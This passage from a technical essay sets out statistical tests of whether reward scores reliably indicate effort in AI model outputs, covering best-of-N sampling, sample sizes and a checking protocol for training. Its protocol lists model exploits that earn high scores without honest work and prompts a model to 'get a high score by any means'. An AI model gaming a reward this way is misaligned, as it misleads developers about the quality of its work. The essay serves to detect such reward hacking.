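Actions are easy to order when they differ in only one way, such as the token budget of a single model. They are harder to order when they differ in several ways, as when a few tokens from a large model cost more than many tokens from a small one. The tester should fix the order before seeing any rewards, because otherwise the order could be chosen to make the condition hold. For example, with two actions and a pass-or-fail reward, one of the two possible orders always satisfies it.

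AI developers can sample output at different effort levels more easily than employers can. An employer can rarely tell half the staff to work less hard for a month and measure the results. A developer can run the same prompts at several token budgets, model sizes or reasoning settings, as often as the budget allows. But these settings may not reproduce the behaviour they are meant to represent. For example, work cut short by a token limit may score quite differently from work in which the model skipped a check it could have run.

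Combining prompts can also mislead. Suppose half of the prompts are hard and score 0 or 1, with a 50% chance of a 1 under low effort and 90% under high effort. The other half are easy and score 1 or 2 with equal probability, whatever the effort. The condition holds for each kind of prompt but fails in the combined data, where the likelihood ratios for scores of 0, 1 and 2 are 0.2, 1.4 and 1.

Distributions are stable under best-of-N because it does not change the model's parameters. They are fairly stable for a paid service until the provider updates its models. Training is meant to change the distributions, and it can also change a verifier's error rates, as in the experiments of Egashira and colleagues with errors that follow a rule.

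### Tests of likelihood ratio ordering

For a pass-or-fail reward, the tester only has to compare two pass rates. Scores with more than two values need a special test, and most such tests treat the condition as the null hypothesis, the assumption that the tester keeps unless the data contradict it.

Roosen and Hennessy sort results into bins. Let $p_{i,j}$ be the probability of bin $j$ at effort level $i$, with both numbered from lowest to highest. The condition then requires that, for neighbouring effort levels and neighbouring bins,

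$$\ln\frac{p_{i,j}}{p_{i,j+1}} \ge \ln\frac{p_{i+1,j}}{p_{i+1,j+1}}.$$

The test statistic measures how far the data are from the nearest set of values that satisfies all these inequalities, allowing for sampling error. The test can compare several effort levels at once, and the samples don't have to be independent of each other.

In their main application, Roosen and Hennessy treated fertilizer as the effort. They used data from agronomists in Iowa, who had grown corn with ten amounts of nitrogen, from 0 to 300 pounds per acre, and recorded 60 yields for each. Roosen and Hennessy compared neighbouring amounts and never rejected the condition at the 5% level. They rejected the reverse order, in which higher yields would be evidence of less nitrogen, in seven of nine comparisons. Between 250 and 300 pounds, they could reject the condition itself at the 10% level. This would be expected if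 extra nitrogen stops helping, as extra tokens can.

With five equally likely bins, the top bin in this test covered the best fifth of yields, so the test couldn't detect a reversal among the top 1%. Tests for continuous scores avoid bins by using the ordinal dominance curve. For every possible score, this curve plots the share of high-effort outputs at or below it on the horizontal axis, and the share of low-effort outputs at or below it on the vertical axis:

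$$R(u) = F_{\text{low}}\big(F_{\text{high}}^{-1}(u)\big).$$

The slope of the curve is the low-effort density divided by the high-effort density, which is the reciprocal of the likelihood ratio. For continuous distributions over the same range of scores, the condition therefore holds exactly when the slope never rises, meaning the curve is concave.

The three-grade example from earlier shows what a violation looks like, although its scores aren't continuous. Its curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.1, 0.5) and (0.7, 0.75) to (1, 1), with slopes of 5, 0.42 and 0.83. The violation is the rise from 0.42 to 0.83. The curve's least concave majorant, which is the lowest concave curve that never falls below it, runs straight from (0.1, 0.5) to (1, 1) and passes 0.083 above the point (0.7, 0.75).

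Carolan and Tebbs (2005), in *Nonparametric tests for and against likelihood ratio ordering in the two-sample problem*, built tests on this gap. They estimate the curve from samples and measure either the area between it and its least concave majorant or the largest distance between them. A large value is evidence against the condition. They judge whether a value is large by comparing it with the values that would arise by chance if the two distributions were identical.

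In *Nonparametric tests of density ratio ordering*, Beare and Moon (2014) proved that this threshold works for the area but not for the largest distance. In one of their simulations, where the condition held and each sample had 500 observations, a test based on the largest distance wrongly rejected the condition about 60% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

Comparing means and variances can't replace a test of the monotone likelihood ratio condition. *On Stochastic Orders and Total Positivity* (2022) compares a pair of normal distributions with a pair of gamma distributions that have the same means and variances. Only the gamma pair satisfies the condition.

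The curve can have the right shape even when the condition fails, if high effort produces scores that low effort never does. Suppose low effort scores 0 or 2 with equal probability and high effort always scores 1. With the axes swapped, the condition should make the curve convex. The swapped curve has only the points (0, 0), (0.5, 0) and (1, 1), which fit a convex shape. But the likelihood ratio is zero at 0, infinite at 1 and zero again at 2, so the condition fails. *On Stochastic Orders and Total Positivity* contains a counterexample of this kind.

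### Why passing a test proves little

A test that assumes the condition holds unless there is enough evidence against it can miss a violation simply because there are too few data. In one of Beare and Moon's simulations, the likelihood ratio is about 0.45 for the worst results, rises to 1.56 for middling ones and falls back to 0.45 for the best, so the best results are as strong evidence of low effort as the worst. With 50 observations in each sample, the valid versions of the test detected this violation only 7% to 11% of the time, barely above their false-alarm rate. With 500, they did so 88% to 93% of the time.

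Roosen and Hennessy's other application shows the same weakness in real data. They used bids from repeated auctions with groups of 15 bidders, and tested whether bids rose from each round to the next in the sense the condition requires. They did not reject the condition in any of the 18 comparisons, but they also did not reject the reverse order in 16 of them, so the data could hardly distinguish the condition from its opposite.

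Beare and Shi, in *An improved bootstrap test of density ratio ordering*, replace the fixed threshold with one computed from the data. They first estimate where the curve is straight, because chance can easily create an apparent violation there. They then draw many new samples from the observed data, with replacement, and record how large the gap becomes by chance in those parts of the curve. In one simulated case with 200 observations per sample, the likelihood ratio fell from 7 to 1/7 across a band containing 3% of high-effort results, then returned to 7. Their method detected this violation about 80 percentage points more often than the fixed threshold did.

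No test of this kind can establish that the condition holds, however much data it uses. Beare and Shi note that any curve that satisfies the condition has curves arbitrarily close to it that violate the condition. Data that fit the condition perfectly will therefore always fit some slight violation too.

A tester can instead start from the null hypothesis that the likelihood ratio fails to rise between at least one pair of neighbouring bins, and reject it only if every pair shows a rise in its own 5% test. Rejection is positive evidence that the ratio rises from bin to bin, but the test can't detect reversals inside a bin. It also can't confirm the condition when the ratio levels off, as it does with Laplace error, even though the condition holds there. A tester who expects the ratio to level off can try to rule out just the falls larger than a chosen margin.

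The range of scores has to be limited as well. Davidson and Duclos (2012) argue in *Testing for Restricted Stochastic Dominance* that, in many settings, data can usefully support first-order stochastic dominance only over a restricted range. Likelihood ratios have the same problem, and they are even harder to estimate where there are few observations.

### How many outputs a check takes

The condition is easy to check for pass-or-fail rewards when effort has a large effect on the pass rate. If the pass rate is 45% under low effort and 60% under high effort, about 170 outputs at each effort level give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If the rates are 79% and 80%, the same test needs about 25,500 outputs at each effort level.

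Continuous scores need far more, because best-of-N depends mostly on the top $1/N$ of scores.

| Part of the score range | Value of N that depends on it | Outputs needed to observe about 100 there |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10 | 1,000 |
| Top 1% | 100 | 10,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Top 0.01% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The tester needs roughly this many outputs at every effort level. Even then, 100 observations give an imprecise estimate. If 100 high-effort and 100 low-effort outputs land in the top bin, the estimated likelihood ratio is 1, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.32. With these counts in each of two bins, the true ratio must rise by a factor of about 1.6 between them for the tester to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

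The check also requires many outputs per prompt. Best-of-N compares outputs for the same prompt, so the top 0.1% has to be the top 0.1% for that prompt. A thousand outputs for each of 100 prompts would provide about 100 such observations. Drawing 100 outputs for each of 1,000 prompts gives the same total number of outputs, but the best output for each prompt then represents roughly its top 1%.

Checking whether scores are evidence of effort requires only a record of the effort setting used for each output. The tester doesn't need anyone to establish which outputs are good, as they would to check whether scores are evidence of quality.

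### What a finite sample can't rule out

However large the sample, scores beyond its range remain unchecked. Gui and colleagues state this precisely for best-of-N. Suppose quality lies between 0 and 1, and two reward models agree except on a share $\delta$ of outputs at the very top of the score range. The expected quality of the selected output then differs between them by at most

$$1-(1-\delta)^N \le N\delta.$$

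If they differ only on the top one in a million scores, the probability of any best-of-1,000 result differs by at most 0.001, which would be hard to detect in an experiment. With best-of-ten-million, the selected output almost always comes from the range where they differ.

They use this to prove that no sample is enough to establish what happens at larger budgets. For any reward model, sample size $K$ and tolerance, there is another reward model whose best-of-N results are within that tolerance of the first model's for every N up to $K$, but whose advantage over random choice eventually disappears as N grows. The same holds for effort if quality is replaced by a marker that is 1 for high-effort outputs and 0 for low-effort ones.

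Even a reward model with mostly Gaussian errors can produce such a reversal, because adding any share of heavy-tailed errors, however small, eventually brings quality back to the average. In one simulation with Student-t errors (30 degrees of freedom), quality was still rising at 512 samples, although a theorem guarantees that it eventually returns to the average. A developer could rule out this return by assuming that errors are log-concave, but the data can't confirm that assumption for unobserved scores.

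Best-of-N can avoid the problem by never using a larger N than the check covered. Training has no equivalent limit, because it can make outputs common that were almost impossible before. Suppose an output has a probability of one in a billion under the reference model, and training raises it to 10%. If the other outputs keep their relative frequencies, the KL divergence from the reference model is only about 1.75. Best-of-15 produces about the same divergence, but its 15 samples would almost never include that output. A small divergence therefore doesn't show that a policy has stayed within the range of outputs a check covered.

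Training rarely makes such a jump in one step, because it can reinforce only outputs that it samples. It usually arrives there through many small changes, so repeating the check during training gives some protection. Egashira and colleagues track their verifiers' errors this way, using the 256 outputs that training already generates at each step. They can do this because their arithmetic problems have an exact checker. Without one, people would have to judge a sample of outputs at each stage.

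### A protocol for one training environment

A developer could put these pieces together as follows, for a single set of tasks with a single reward:

1. List the actions. These could be three token budgets for the same model, plus each known exploit, which the developer can sample by telling the model to get a high score by any means. Rank larger budgets above smaller ones and every exploit below honest work.
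2. Before looking at any scores, fix the prompts, the bins and the largest N the system will use. For N up to 1,000, draw 1,000 outputs per action for each of 100 prompts.
3. Confirm on a small sample that larger budgets really do produce better work. If they don't, a test on these budgets would reveal little about useful effort.
4. For each pair of actions, rank the outputs for each prompt together, then combine the ranks across prompts. With equal numbers from both actions, combining ranks can't create a violation that no single prompt has, as combining raw scores did above. It can still hide one.
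5. Run Beare and Shi's test to look for violations, and the bin-by-bin test to look for positive evidence. Treat each prompt as one unit when resampling, because outputs for the same prompt aren't independent.
6. Read the highest-scoring outputs and add any new exploit to the list. Repeat the whole check at set points during training, using the current model.

With three budgets and one exploit, each round takes 400,000 outputs. At an average of 2,000 tokens per output and an assumed price of \$5 per million tokens, a round would cost about \$4,000, plus scoring. Many developers could afford that, although long agentic tasks would cost far more.

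The result should determine what the developer does next:

| Result | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| A known exploit scores higher on average than honest work | Blocking the exploit or changing the reward before training |
| The condition fails only among the highest scores | Best-of-N with N small enough to avoid those scores, or a pass mark below them |
| The condition fails, but higher effort clearly raises the chance of reaching every score level | Using any reward that rises with the score to favour effort among the listed actions, but not treating the highest scores as the best evidence of it |
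| Neither test reaches a conclusion | Nothing about the condition, only collecting more outputs or using wider bins |
| The likelihood ratio rises between every pair of bins | Treating a score in a higher bin as evidence of more effort, for these actions, similar prompts, the current model and N up to 1,000 |
| The condition holds at first but fails later in training | Going back to the last version that passed and looking for what changed |

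Even the most favourable result covers only the actions that someone listed. This is a serious gap for a capable model, because the most important exploits may be ones its developers haven't seen.

### Cheaper substitutes

Developers more often use checks that don't vary effort at all. Each one covers part of the problem:

| Check | What it needs | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
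| Verifier error rates | Outputs known to be right or wrong | Whether right answers currently pass more often than wrong ones | Which errors training will make common |
| Static audit of a test suite | Outputs from the untrained model and a stricter set of tests | Which tests pass wrong programs | How much those tests will harm the trained model |
| Tail statistic | Many scored outputs of known quality | Whether the highest-scoring outputs are worse than average | What happens outside the sample or after training |
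| Distortion index | A differentiable reward model and experts' views on what matters | Which qualities the reward probably neglects or overrates | Whether a model will actually exploit the imbalance |

Error rates and static audits are the most useful for finding faults a developer can repair. The tail statistic is better for deciding how many samples to draw. The distortion index is the only one of the four that requires no outputs, but it is still only a proposal. An estimated learning curve comes closer to checking the condition because it varies effort, but it predicts only average performance, not the whole distribution of scores.

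Gui and colleagues suggest another inexpensive way to check whether a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. The developer takes outputs known to be wrong and plots the logarithm of the share that score above each level. As the score rises, the line gets steeper with Gaussian errors, becomes straight with Laplace errors, and flattens out with heavy-tailed errors. The plot needs no high-quality outputs, but it is least reliable at the highest scores, where there are few outputs. It also doesn't show whether good outputs have the same errors as bad ones.

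There is less reason to rely on substitutes when the verifier is pass-or-fail. Running the same prompts at two effort settings and comparing a few hundred results is enough to detect a substantial difference.
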